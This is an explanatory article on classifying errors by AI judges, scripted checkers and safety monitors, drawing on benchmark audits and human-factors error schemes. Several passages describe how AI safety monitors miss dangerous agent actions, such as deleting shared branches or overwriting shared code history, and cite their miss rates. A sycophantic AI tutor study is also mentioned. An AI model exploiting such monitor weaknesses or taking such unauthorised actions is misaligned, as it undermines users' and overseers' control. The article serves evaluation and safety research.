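# Reliable taxonomies of errors made by AI monitors and evaluators

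## Monitors, evaluators and the study of their errors

An AI evaluator is an automated system that grades the output of another AI system. An AI monitor is one that watches another AI system at work and flags misconduct or danger. Both make mistakes, and an error taxonomy sorts those mistakes into categories so that researchers can count each kind and decide what to fix. Accident investigators and software engineers have used such taxonomies for decades. The counts mean little if two people sort the same mistakes differently, so much of the effort goes into defining categories that different people can apply consistently.

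### Checkers, judges and monitors

The simplest evaluator is a scripted checker, a program that compares a task's result with a stored answer or inspects the state of the software after the task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks for testing AI agents, which are models that act on their own. The task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly answered, in a full sentence, that the park closest to Portland is Acadia National Park, but the checker was configured to accept only the park's name and marked the answer wrong. Six experts reviewed 1,302 agent runs for the study, and the checkers accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

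Benchmarks publish the checkers' results as official scores, so these mistakes affect the leaderboard. On WebArena, an agent built on GPT-4o had a success rate of 42.3% according to the experts' labels, and one built on Qwen2.5-VL had 33.3%. The checkers ranked the Qwen agent higher, with 29.5% to the GPT-4o agent's 25.6%.

An AI judge replaces the script with a language model. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to write a new script for each task. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 judges, combining six designs with five language models, on 931 runs by agents that operate a smartphone. The judges' agreement with human labels ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. In the simplest design, the judge receives the task and up to 48 screenshots of the run, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure with a confidence level and a short reason.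 Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks many times and the training program strengthens whatever behavior scored well, including failed attempts that the judge wrongly accepted.

Monitors protect live systems from harmful actions, such as those an AI agent might take by mistake. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can delete files and change shared code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks any commands the user has not authorised. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (parallel copies of the code) and it prepares to delete branches on the shared server, the monitor should block the command because the user may have meant only local copies. This monitor became the default on most of the company's individual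 and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Other monitors raise alerts for people to read afterwards. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. Because staff see such a small share of the runs, a miss can go unnoticed unless someone reports the same event through another channel.

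### Three layers of error

Each entry in a table of evaluator errors involves a system under judgement, an evaluator that judges it, and a coder (the person or model that assigns the evaluator's mistake to a category). A case from Lù and colleagues illustrates all three roles. A user asked a shopping agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the cereal and put it in the cart, but mistakenly stopped without buying it. A judge built on GPT-4o then wrongly wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal, and passed the run. The researchers, acting as coders, filed the judge's mistake under "missed instruction details".

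That label would describe the agent equally well, since the agent missed the same detail. Many category names have this ambiguity. For example, Wang and colleagues call one judge error "partial completion", which literally describes what the agent did and the judge overlooked. A coder who loses track of whose error is being classified will end up cataloguing agents' failures.

A single paper can also report agreement figures that measure different things. In Wang and colleagues' study, nine graduate students labelled the runs as successes or failures, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time, which reflects how clearly people can tell whether an agent succeeded. The best judge matched the students' final labels on 90.9% of runs, which reflects the judge's performance. Two raters then sorted a sample of 30 judge errors into seven categories and agreed on 29. Only this last figure bears on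 whether the taxonomy is reliable.

### Verdicts, misses and false alarms

A verdict is the single decision an evaluator or monitor gives on one case. The reference label is the decision researchers treat as correct, usually from human review or a program that checks the outcome. An error is a verdict that differs from the reference label, and it is either a miss or a false alarm. A miss accepts a faulty case, such as a failed run or a dangerous command. A false alarm rejects or flags an acceptable case, as the WebArena checker did with Acadia National Park.

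Most papers instead use "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings depend on what the researchers chose to call positive. Wang and colleagues count a successful run as a positive. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests monitors on 3,010 samples of good and bad conduct, counts misbehaviour as a positive. The same kind of mistake therefore has opposite names in the two papers.

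| | Verdict accepts the case | Verdict rejects or flags the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Case is faulty** | **Miss.** Judge of success: false positive. Monitor of misconduct: false negative. | Correct. Judge of success: true negative. Monitor of misconduct: true positive. |
| **Case is acceptable** | Correct. Judge of success: true positive. Monitor of misconduct: true negative. | **False alarm.** Judge of success: false negative. Monitor of misconduct: false positive. |

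The two rates have different denominators:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{misses}}{\text{all faulty cases}} \qquad\qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{all acceptable cases}}$$

In the notation of Yang and colleagues, where TP, FP, TN and FN stand for true and false positives and negatives, a monitor's miss rate is FN/(TP + FN) and its false alarm rate is FP/(TN + FP). A judge of success counts successes as positives, so its miss rate is FP/(TN + FP) and its false alarm rate is FN/(TP + FN). Recall, the share of positives that a system finds, therefore has a different meaning for each. A monitor with a recall of 90% has a miss rate of 10%. The scripted checkers judge success, so their recall of 55.9% means that they raised false alarms on 44.1% of the good runs.

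The checkers' precision was 83.8%, so 16.2% of the runs they accepted were failures. Their miss rate is a different figure, the share of failed runs that they accepted.

A designer can usually lower a monitor's miss rate by letting its false alarm rate rise, or the reverse. Anthropic's monitor has two stages, a quick filter that leans towards blocking and a slower review of whatever the filter caught. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the review added, the monitor blocked only 0.4% of benign actions but let through 17% of dangerous ones, in a set of 52 that Anthropic collected from real sessions. Across the 22 models that Yang and colleagues tried as monitors, miss rate and false alarm rate had a correlation of −0.54, though some models did badly on both.

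### What a taxonomy adds to an error rate

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference label, does not distinguish misses from false alarms. Wang and colleagues ran the judge design from AgentRewardBench on Qwen2.5-VL, and the design from another benchmark, SPA-Bench, on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their accuracies were nearly equal, at 84.9% and 84.7%. The data contained 492 successful and 439 failed runs. Precision and recall imply that the Qwen judge made about 118 misses and 23 false alarms on these runs, while the Claude judge made about 36 misses and 106 false alarms, so one judge needs to become stricter and the other more lenient.

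Which of the two errors does more harm depends on the use. Wang and colleagues trained two phone agents, each on rewards from a different judge, and both judges were 88.8% accurate. The agent whose judge had fewer misses solved 42.6% of an easy set of tasks at its best point in training, against 39.9% for the other. But the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so this is weak evidence that misses are the more harmful error in training.

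Dividing errors into false alarms and misses is less useful for deciding how to fix a judge than sorting them into finer categories. Wang and colleagues also collected the runs that at least four of five judge designs got wrong. When the judges used GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, 30 of them false alarms, and the most common fault was relying on the last screenshot when the agent had finished the task earlier. Showing the judge more of the run might fix that. With Qwen there were 78, of which 71 were misses, and the judge had typically overlooked a condition in the task, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or accepted half-finished work. Extra screenshots would do little to help a judge that has not checked what the task required.

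An evaluator's overall recall can also hide large differences between fault types. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a checker with eight rules that caught every fault of four types and none of two others. One extra rule, written afterwards, caught all 50 faults in which an agent used the wrong tool and raised no false alarms on clean runs. The drawback is that it also flagged 27 of 47 agent episodes that the original checker had passed.

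*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives a clear case for sorting errors before repairing anything. It compares the automated quality gate for a coffee company's ordering agent in Singapore with human review of 100 conversations. The reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate failed none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, 114 of the judge's free-text notes described defects in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. The scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalization, and 113 of the 114 notes went under brand voice. The gate also didn't use the scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The gate therefore needed the right headings and a connection to the scores. From the miss rate alone, an engineer would probably have concluded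 that the judge was too weak and bought a better model, which would not have fixed either problem.

### Reliability, validity and usefulness

A coding scheme is reliable if coders who work separately put the same cases in the same categories. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey for computational linguists, Artstein and Poesio argue that coders who consistently produce similar results must understand the instructions similarly. If nearly all cases fall into one category, two coders will often agree by chance, which makes the percentage of agreement misleadingly high. Researchers therefore report a coefficient that corrects for chance, a kind of measure that Carletta (1996) recommended to the same field in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*. One such coefficient, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses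 the same two reference points (*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, 2021). In Wang and colleagues' study, 29 agreements out of 30 gave a kappa of 0.957.

A category is valid if it captures what it claims to capture. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity, since coders who contradict one another cannot all be right. But reliability does not guarantee validity. The coffee company's judge was almost perfectly consistent in filing cart defects under brand voice, and was wrong nearly every time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory from the social sciences to AI judges, lists content validity as one part of validity. A measure has content validity if it covers every relevant aspect of its subject. The three headings also lack this, since half of the 30 recurring problems that Zhang and colleagues' reviewers confirmed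 belonged to areas for which the form had no heading.

Such a gap can overturn a research finding. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip, one of which had instructions naming the wrong city. When the agents could read each other's messages, an AI judge's hallucination score for the team rose from 0.289 to 0.554. The error seemed to be spreading, but the judge was told to flag any statement that conflicted with the facts, including a planner's remark that a colleague had the wrong city. Rodrigues had three other models relabel the outputs, separating values an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. The rise disappeared for asserted values (a change of −0.02, with a margin of error that includes zero).

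Measuring agreement had not revealed the problem. When the new labels counted every mention of a wrong value, they matched the original judge's flags with a kappa of 0.708. Rodrigues withdrew an earlier claim that sharing messages contaminates the team. The distinction between mention and assertion is better supported than the conclusion that no errors spread, because no human has yet checked the new labels and some later runs showed a small rise in asserted errors.

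Judges more generally show the same weakness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests whether a judge's verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and whether it changes when a small edit alters that quality. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first test scored only 0.319 on the second.

When an error category names a cause, one way to check its validity is to fix that cause and see whether the errors go away. If judges err because they rely on the last screenshot, giving them more screenshots should remove those errors in particular. Wang and colleagues' plain judge, run on GPT-5-mini, was 87.1% accurate with three screenshots and 91.2% accurate with sixteen smaller ones. This improvement fits the diagnosis, but we can't tell from overall accuracy which errors went away.

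The third property is usefulness, which a scheme can lack even if it has the other two. Coders could sort judge errors by the length of the task description with near-perfect agreement and complete accuracy, but the categories would not help anyone decide what to fix. A useful category changes a decision, though sometimes only by ruling out a repair. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its monitor had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For instance, it treated a request to clean up work as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. A longer list of dangerous commands would not have caught those misses. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions instead, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

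## Deciding that the evaluator was wrong and what counts as one error

Every count of evaluator errors assumes that the reference label is right. But sometimes the label is wrong, nobody could have completed the task, or the record of the run has too little information for anyone to judge it. A coder who files such a case under "overlooked a condition" wrongly blames the evaluator. Researchers therefore need a gate, a decision about whether the evaluator was wrong at all, before they sort cases into categories. They also need to define what counts as one error, because the same runs can yield one error or ten thousand depending on the definition.

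### Where disagreements come from

Wrong labels can account for most of a good judge's apparent errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns a verdict and its probability without any reasoning. One test used 240 answers from HaluEval, a dataset that labels each answer as either supported by a source text or hallucinated. A team member who could not see the labels or the verdicts reviewed every answer on which at least one judge disagreed with the label. Both judges disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and the review found the label wrong in 24 of them. Correcting the labels reduced GPT-6's errors from 32 to 4 and JEV's from 30 to 10, which reversed their ranking. In a taxonomy of GPT-6's original 32 errors, 28 would have been labelling mistakes in the dataset.

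When two judges both disagree with a label, the label is worth checking, but it may still be right. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the review found the judges right on only 5 of 14 such items. On JudgeBench, a harder set of the same kind, 10 of 15 such items had no clear winner, usually because both responses were acceptable. It makes little sense to ask why a judge erred when either choice was defensible.

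A judge can also appear wrong because the reference label records something different from what the judge was asked to assess. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted a false claim in source passages, had language models answer questions from them, and asked judges whether the answers contained any error against the original passages. The reference label recorded only whether an answer had repeated the planted claim. One reviewer examined 25 apparent false alarms and nine apparent misses. In 22 of the apparent false alarms, the judge had correctly found some other error. Two others came from mistaken labels, and one was unclear. In one case, the judge objected to an answer that credited the SEC, the US securities regulator, with a change in lease accounting that the source attributed to FASB, which sets accounting standards. Six of the apparent misses were genuine. Because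 the sample was targeted and had only one reviewer, these proportions may not hold for judges in general.

As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, a judge's measured error rate is how often it disagrees with the human annotator, who may also be wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will have a measured error rate of 5%. Researchers who know how often the annotators err can correct for this, provided that the annotators and the judge make their mistakes independently. But a coder still can't tell from the corrected rate which of the errors are real.

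The task itself may be at fault. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) divides defects in agent benchmarks into four groups, including errors in the reference solution, the evaluation script and the task instructions. Instructions can omit a requirement, be contradictory or be impossible to follow, for example when the translation of a maths problem drops a clause.

### An audit of 150 failed runs

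Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, put a gate of this kind ahead of their classification. They took 150 runs by agents that operate websites and desktop software, all of which the official checkers had scored as failures. The runs came from five benchmarks, and 93 of them came from the collection that Lù and colleagues had assembled for AgentRewardBench. In the first stage, coders gave each run one of four labels:

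- **Genuine agent failure:** the agent did not do what the task asked, and a person grading the run would fail it too.
- **Evaluator false negative:** the agent achieved the required result, but the checker marked the run as a failure. This is a false alarm.
- **Broken task:** the task is impossible, its reference is out of date, or the environment prevents the agent from finishing.
- **Unclear:** the released evidence cannot settle the matter.

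Only genuine failures went on to the second stage, where coders assigned the earliest failure that decided the outcome to one of nine causes, grouped under planning, execution and checking of results. Dong and colleagues wanted to diagnose agents, so they excluded the evaluators' errors after the first stage. A study of evaluators can use the same first stage and classify the false alarms instead.

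Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 runs using a written codebook, the agents' reasoning and actions, and the screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, made up of the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed at either stage and 30 on which they had agreed. The groups did not see the models' labels or each other's. Where the groups agreed, their label became final, and where they differed, a majority vote decided. For the other 46 runs, Dong and colleagues used the label the models had agreed on.

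The official verdict was wrong for 23 runs, or 15.3% of all runs (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Evaluator errors caused 16 of these wrong verdicts (10.7%) and broken tasks caused 7 (4.7%).

| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
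| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| **All** | **150** | **122** | **16** | **7** | **5** | **15.3%** |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same share of wrong verdicts, but all five on WebArena were evaluator errors and all five on AssistantBench were broken tasks. In one WebArena run, the checker rejected a correct list of five book recommendations from a forum. In one AssistantBench run, an agent looking for a place to eat hit a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. More flexible answer matching would help on WebArena but not on AssistantBench. OSWorld had both problems, including a task to report the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. Each benchmark had only 23 to 57 runs, so the individual rates are rough, and WorkArena's rate of zero may be luck.

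The four coders applied the gate differently. On the 104 runs that all of them judged, Claude found 8 of the official verdicts wrong (7.7%), GPT-5.5 and one human group each found 14 (13.5%), and the other human group found 21 (20.2%). Coders with the same total did not necessarily pick the same runs. Kappa between people and models ranged from 0.19 to 0.32, while kappa between the two human groups was 0.59. Agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample, because Dong and colleagues deliberately filled this set with hard cases, including every run that divided the models.

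The two models agreed more on the first stage (kappa 0.71) than on the second, which diagnosed why an agent had failed (kappa 0.41). They gave different first-stage labels to only about 11 of the 150 runs, so most of their 74 disagreements were about the cause of failure. The breakdown of causes therefore rests on weaker agreement than the 15.3% figure does.

When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed its first-stage verdict on 12 runs and Claude on 13. The count of evaluator errors fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude, and their first-stage kappa fell to 0.60. A coder who cannot see that the agent succeeded will probably accept the official verdict of failure, which makes the evaluator look more accurate than it is.

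An "unclear" label is useful here because it stops coders from guessing. HLE-Verified, an audit described in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), similarly sorts exam questions into verified, revised and uncertain. But coders may not use such labels even when they are available. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of machine translations from Pali, let coders answer that the reference was faulty or that they needed more context. On 300 validation passages, neither the author's labels nor the majority labels of three AI judges included either answer. Perhaps no passage had those problems, or perhaps the coders went straight to rating the translation. Asking coders about the reference in a separate question, before showing them any error categories, would make the second explanation less likely.

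### Errors that the sample leaves out

Dong and colleagues sampled only failing verdicts, so they could find false alarms but not misses. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) covered passes as well. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, three experts reviewed 496 runs on four benchmarks for agents that use software tools, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). On τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, the 11 disagreements were eight false alarms and three misses. In one of the misses, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent passed the conversation to a human without returning anything. The checker passed the run because the database was unchanged, which matched the expected result. Vaghasiya and colleagues also present their own benchmark as an alternative, so they have an interest in finding faults in the others.

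Misses may be the more common problem in some checkers. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks with a separate checking program for each. Language models looked for flaws in the programs' code, and the auditors then ran test solutions to confirm them. The checkers for 27 of the 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. Among 158 suspected flaws that survived an attempt to refute them, 91 made the checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One checker, for a task about finding active genes, did not penalise wrong genes in the answer. These figures are counts of flaws in code, which may rarely affect real runs, but an audit of failed runs would have missed the flaws that made checkers too lenient.

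The choice of cases for human review can hide errors in a similar way. To save time, reviewers often look only at cases where two judges disagree. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistaken beliefs, reviewed all 530 disagreements between two AI judges and a random 100 cases where the judges agreed. The review overturned 10 passes among those 100. Both judges had wrongly passed these cases, so a review of disagreements alone would have missed them.

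### Runs with no answer to grade

Some disagreements arise because a run produced no gradable answer. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) tested LAMBDA, a data-analysis agent, on 153 questions with single-number answers. They separate whether a run produces a number that a grader can assess, whether the grader accepts it, and whether a human finds that it matches the stored answer. LAMBDA is designed for conversation and ends its replies with suggestions for further analysis. Its first attempt produced a gradable answer in only 55 runs. Follow-up prompts that asked for one number and nothing else raised this to 149.

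The follow-ups made the grader look much better. A human reviewer found that 72 of the answers matched the stored ones. A grader built on a language model accepted 70 of these with follow-ups and 25 without. Zheng and Hsu count the 47 it did not accept without follow-ups as false negatives, which combines runs that had nothing to grade with runs that were graded wrongly. In 78 of the 94 runs that the follow-ups rescued, the grader had found no answer in the earlier output. A better grader would not have helped much in those runs, but a clearer request to the agent did.

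Three of their cases look alike in a table of failed grades and need different labels:

- LAMBDA correctly calculated that 0.61 of borrowers owned a home or had a mortgage, but it also printed several rows of data. A rule-based grader picked up the number 2 from a line of code that rounded the result to two decimal places, and failed the run. This is a false alarm.
- Asked for the rate of an event, LAMBDA calculated 4.4, which was right, and added three numbered suggestions. The system found nine candidate numbers and asked again. At that point there was no answer to grade.
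- Asked for a p-value, a measure of statistical significance, LAMBDA gave 0.006 and the stored answer was 0.012. The agent had tested for a difference in one direction and the stored answer allowed for both. Zheng and Hsu consider the agent's choice defensible. The grader applied the stored answer correctly, so any doubt concerns the reference.

Evaluators can also fail to answer. Li and colleagues counted a judge's invalid outputs as errors, and one model, Qwen3.6 27B, returned valid verdicts on only 4,998 of 5,172 cases, partly because of rate limits. On a set of 64 easy control questions, all three of its errors were invalid outputs. Invalid outputs should be counted as service failures rather than misjudgements, because they give a coder no judgement to examine.

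### The unit of coding

Once the gate has shown that an evaluator erred, the researcher must decide how many errors to record. The number depends on the unit of coding, which is the thing that receives a label and is counted once. Several units are common.

Counting each wrong *verdict* as one error suits comparisons between evaluators, but the count grows with the number of judges. In Selvam and Ghosh's data, 18 answers reported that their sources conflicted. Three judges assessed each answer and produced 46 apparent false alarms in total.

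A *rubric item* is one criterion or check within a verdict. Coding errors by item shows which check needs repair, but tasks with long rubrics will contribute more errors than tasks with short ones. The items must also stay the same from run to run. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that the judge in the LiveMCPBench benchmark writes new criteria for every task each time it runs, so an item from one run may not exist in the next.

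A *passage* is a stretch of text within an output. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) uses sections of medical answers and describes a second review of 834 of them, including 389 that only an AI judge had flagged. Most of the 834 contained an error. Passages show where in a long answer the evaluator went wrong, but coders have to agree on where each passage begins and ends.

A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, and is the unit Dong and colleagues used. Leaderboards usually count runs too, but counting by run hides any second error in the same attempt. An *episode* is a single incident, such as an agent's attempt to delete shared files, even if it sets off several alerts or continues into another run. Episodes are probably closest to what the staff who handle a monitor's alerts care about. They are also the hardest to tell apart, because two coders may disagree about whether a second attempt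 belongs to the same incident.

The choice of what counts as one error can greatly change the total. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an early version of an auditing agent 220 times on bundles of ten invented financial documents, and their monitors produced 10,453 findings. One monitor, which checks whether the extracted data has a basis in the document, produced 10,057 of these, or 96%. A single defect caused them. The agent used an invoice template on every document, including bank statements and shipping records.

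| Monitor | Findings | Runs flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of extracted data | 10,057 | 100% | One defect, the invoice template |
| Missing documents | 220 | 100% | One fault in the test setup |
| Two monitors that compare runs | 97 | 41% | Varying effects of poor integration |

Two other monitors account for the remaining 79 findings. The first monitor's output is 46 times as large as the second's when counted in findings, but the two are equal when counted in runs or defects. The monitors that compare runs produce under 1% of the findings but flag 41% of the runs, and 23 of their findings are rated critical.

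The findings about missing documents also show why the gate comes first. The test software had counted hidden system files as documents, so it gave the monitor an expected count of 20 when there were 10. The monitor correctly reported the mismatch, but the agent had not lost any documents. This one mistake produced 220 of the 243 findings that Boston and colleagues' rules sent to people for investigation.

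A large count can also hide that a monitor has found none of the errors it was supposed to find. Of the 120 bundles, 100 had a second version with a planted error, such as a wrong total. The monitors' findings were indistinguishable with and without the planted error, because findings about the template defect far outnumbered all others.

### One case from gate to count

Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a τ²-Bench run that illustrates both decisions. A customer asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and to give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. The checker failed the run because the final reply did not contain "1628", but the experts passed it.

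A coder first confirms that there is an answer to grade. The evidence is sufficient, since the record includes the conversation, the agent's actions and the state of the database. The task was also possible. The database ended in the expected state and all five expected actions matched. The last check is the stored answer, $1,628, which includes the cost of the reservations that the customer was cancelling, so the coder should record the error as a wrong reference.

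Dong and colleagues' four labels don't include a separate one for this case. Their definitions would probably make it an evaluator false negative, because the outcome satisfies the task and the checker rejects it. The cause of the rejection affects how to repair the evaluator. If a coder files the case under rigid text matching, an engineer might replace the text match with a language model that accepts other wordings, and the new evaluator would still reject $708. Researchers who later used the official result as the reference label for testing an AI judge would also record a miss whenever the judge correctly passed this run.

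The case can then be counted in three ways:

- By verdict, there is one wrong decision out of one.
- By check, there is one wrong result out of seven, taking the database, the five actions and the wording of the reply as separate checks.
- By passage, there are two errors, because the agent gave the total once during the conversation and again at the end, and the stored answer contradicts it both times.

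The count by verdict also grows with every new run of the task. If ten agents answered $708, the checker would produce ten wrong verdicts from one wrong number, and correcting that number would remove them all.

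## How human factors schemes separate what happened from why

In the τ²-Bench case, a coder could find the cause of the checker's error by looking up the stored total. The causes of human errors are usually harder to find. An investigator may know that a pilot landed with the flaps up, but not whether the pilot forgot them, misread an instrument or ignored a rule. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with one another, have developed classification schemes for this problem. In many of them, coders record what visibly happened separately from why it happened. The same separation is useful for AI judges, although some "why" categories depend on facts about a person's mind that may have no counterpart in a model.

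### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Several well-known categories depend on what a person intended. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend, such as putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, separates slips from other errors with three questions:

1. Did the person intend to act? If not, the action was involuntary, and Reason does not count it as an error.
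2. Did the action go as planned? If not, it was a slip (a failure to carry out the plan correctly) or a lapse (a failure of memory).
3. If the action went as planned, did it achieve its purpose? If not, it was probably a mistake, meaning that the plan itself was inadequate.

In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and one who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake. A reviewer could not identify the first error as a slip from the prescription alone, because a physician who wrongly believed that 5 milligrams was the right dose would have written the same thing and made a mistake.

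Coders therefore need evidence of what the person planned, which often means the person's own account. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. The driver told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus." Because the driver normally used a single-decker on that route, Reason treats the crash as a slip in which the driver followed a strong habit. If the driver had believed the bridge was high enough for a double-decker, the same crash would have been a mistake.

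Norman also sorts slips by their presumed source. A slip can arise when a person forms an intention, when the wrong stored pattern of action becomes active, or when the right one starts at the wrong moment. Norman examined about 1,000 incidents, including 200 from a personal collection, and tried to have them recorded immediately, along with what the person had been thinking. Many cases still fit more than one category, and Norman thinks most slips have several causes. For example, one person picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" at it. Norman classifies this as misjudging the situation, but adds that a habit could also have taken over.

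Coders could avoid these inferences by recording only behaviour, such as whether someone omitted a step or substituted one action for another. Norman and Reason both object that such categories reveal little about the process behind an error. Reason points out that a person may omit a step because they never planned it, forgot the intention, skipped it while working or failed to notice the gap when checking. The objection is sound if the aim is to explain errors. But two coders with the same log can usually agree that a step is missing, and will probably find it much harder to agree on why.

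The categories can also overlap. Under Reason's 1990 definition, quoted in the university course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a failure of execution is a slip or lapse whether or not the plan was adequate. Someone can therefore make a slip or lapse while following an inadequate plan, and a coder who has to choose one label will leave out half of the explanation.

Identifying a violation requires still more evidence. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, define violations as wilful disregard for the rules that govern safe flight. A coder must find out what the rule was, whether the person knew it and whether they chose to break it. The rule is usually written down, but the other two questions are about the person's state of mind. Reason notes that failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

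### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied the operators of industrial plants, classified behaviour by how people control their actions. *Skill-based* behaviour is practised and largely automatic, like riding a bicycle. In *rule-based* behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation and follows a stored procedure. In *knowledge-based* behaviour, the person faces an unfamiliar situation, has no suitable procedure, and has to work out a plan from an understanding of the system.

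Reason uses these levels to classify mistakes. The physician with the wrong formula made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that patients with kidney disease need a lower dose makes a knowledge-based mistake. Slips and lapses occur mainly at the skill-based level, during routine tasks.

To choose a level, a coder needs to know how familiar the person was with the task. The same action may be automatic for a veteran and rule-based for a trainee, and Rasmussen acknowledged that the boundary between those two levels depends on training and attention. Interviews help more with rule-based actions, because people can usually report the rules they followed but cannot describe how they perform a practised movement.

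After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, an operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents that the plant's designers had anticipated. A record of the gauge reading and the operator's actions would not have shown that he was applying a rule to a situation it was not written for.

### The visible form and its origin

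Rasmussen, Pedersen and colleagues (1981), in *Classification system for reporting events involving human malfunctions*, turned these ideas into a reporting system for nuclear plants. They rejected a single tree in which each event has one place. Instead, a coder describes each event on several facets. A facet is one question asked of every error, with its own set of answers. Four of the facets show how the questions become harder to answer from a written record:

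- **External mode:** What was the observable effect on the task? Someone might have omitted an act, performed it at the wrong time or worked on the wrong component.
- **Internal malfunction:** Which step in the person's decision went wrong first? The steps include detecting a problem, identifying the state of the plant, choosing a goal and carrying out the procedure.
- **Mechanism:** What psychological process was involved? A person might have fallen back on a habit or made an assumption instead of looking for information.
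- **Cause:** What event or change in normal working conditions led to the error? Examples are a distraction and inadequate information about the state of the plant.

Rasmussen and colleagues expected plant staff to record the external mode on printed forms, along with conditions such as noise and the time of the shift. They left the other three facets to specialists, who would also interview people at the plant. This divides the work according to the evidence available to each group, and a study of AI judges could do something similar.

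Even specialists need conventions to classify some errors. Suppose a repairer correctly diagnoses a fault, then does the repair steps in the wrong order after misjudging the state of the equipment. Coders could classify this error under either identification or procedure. Rasmussen and colleagues choose procedure because the repairer diagnosed the original fault correctly, and they describe this choice as a convention. Such a rule can make coders more consistent, but it cannot establish what the repairer was thinking.

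They also distinguish causes from standing conditions. Constant noise in a room makes errors more likely but does not count as a cause, whereas a sudden interruption does. They warn that event reports rarely contain reliable information about causes. An investigator who traces an accident to a person tends to stop there, partly because it is hard to follow the chain of events through someone's thoughts.

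Hollnagel's (1998) book *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)* makes a similar separation with terms borrowed from biology. It calls the visible form of an error, such as an action at the wrong time, the phenotype, and the error's origin the genotype. The origin may lie in the individual, the technology or the organisation. An online summary with the same title further divides individual origins into specific cognitive functions and the person's temporary or permanent characteristics. A coder can often identify the phenotype from a log or recording, but needs evidence about equipment and working practices to identify technological and organisational origins, and must make an inference about the person to identify cognitive ones.

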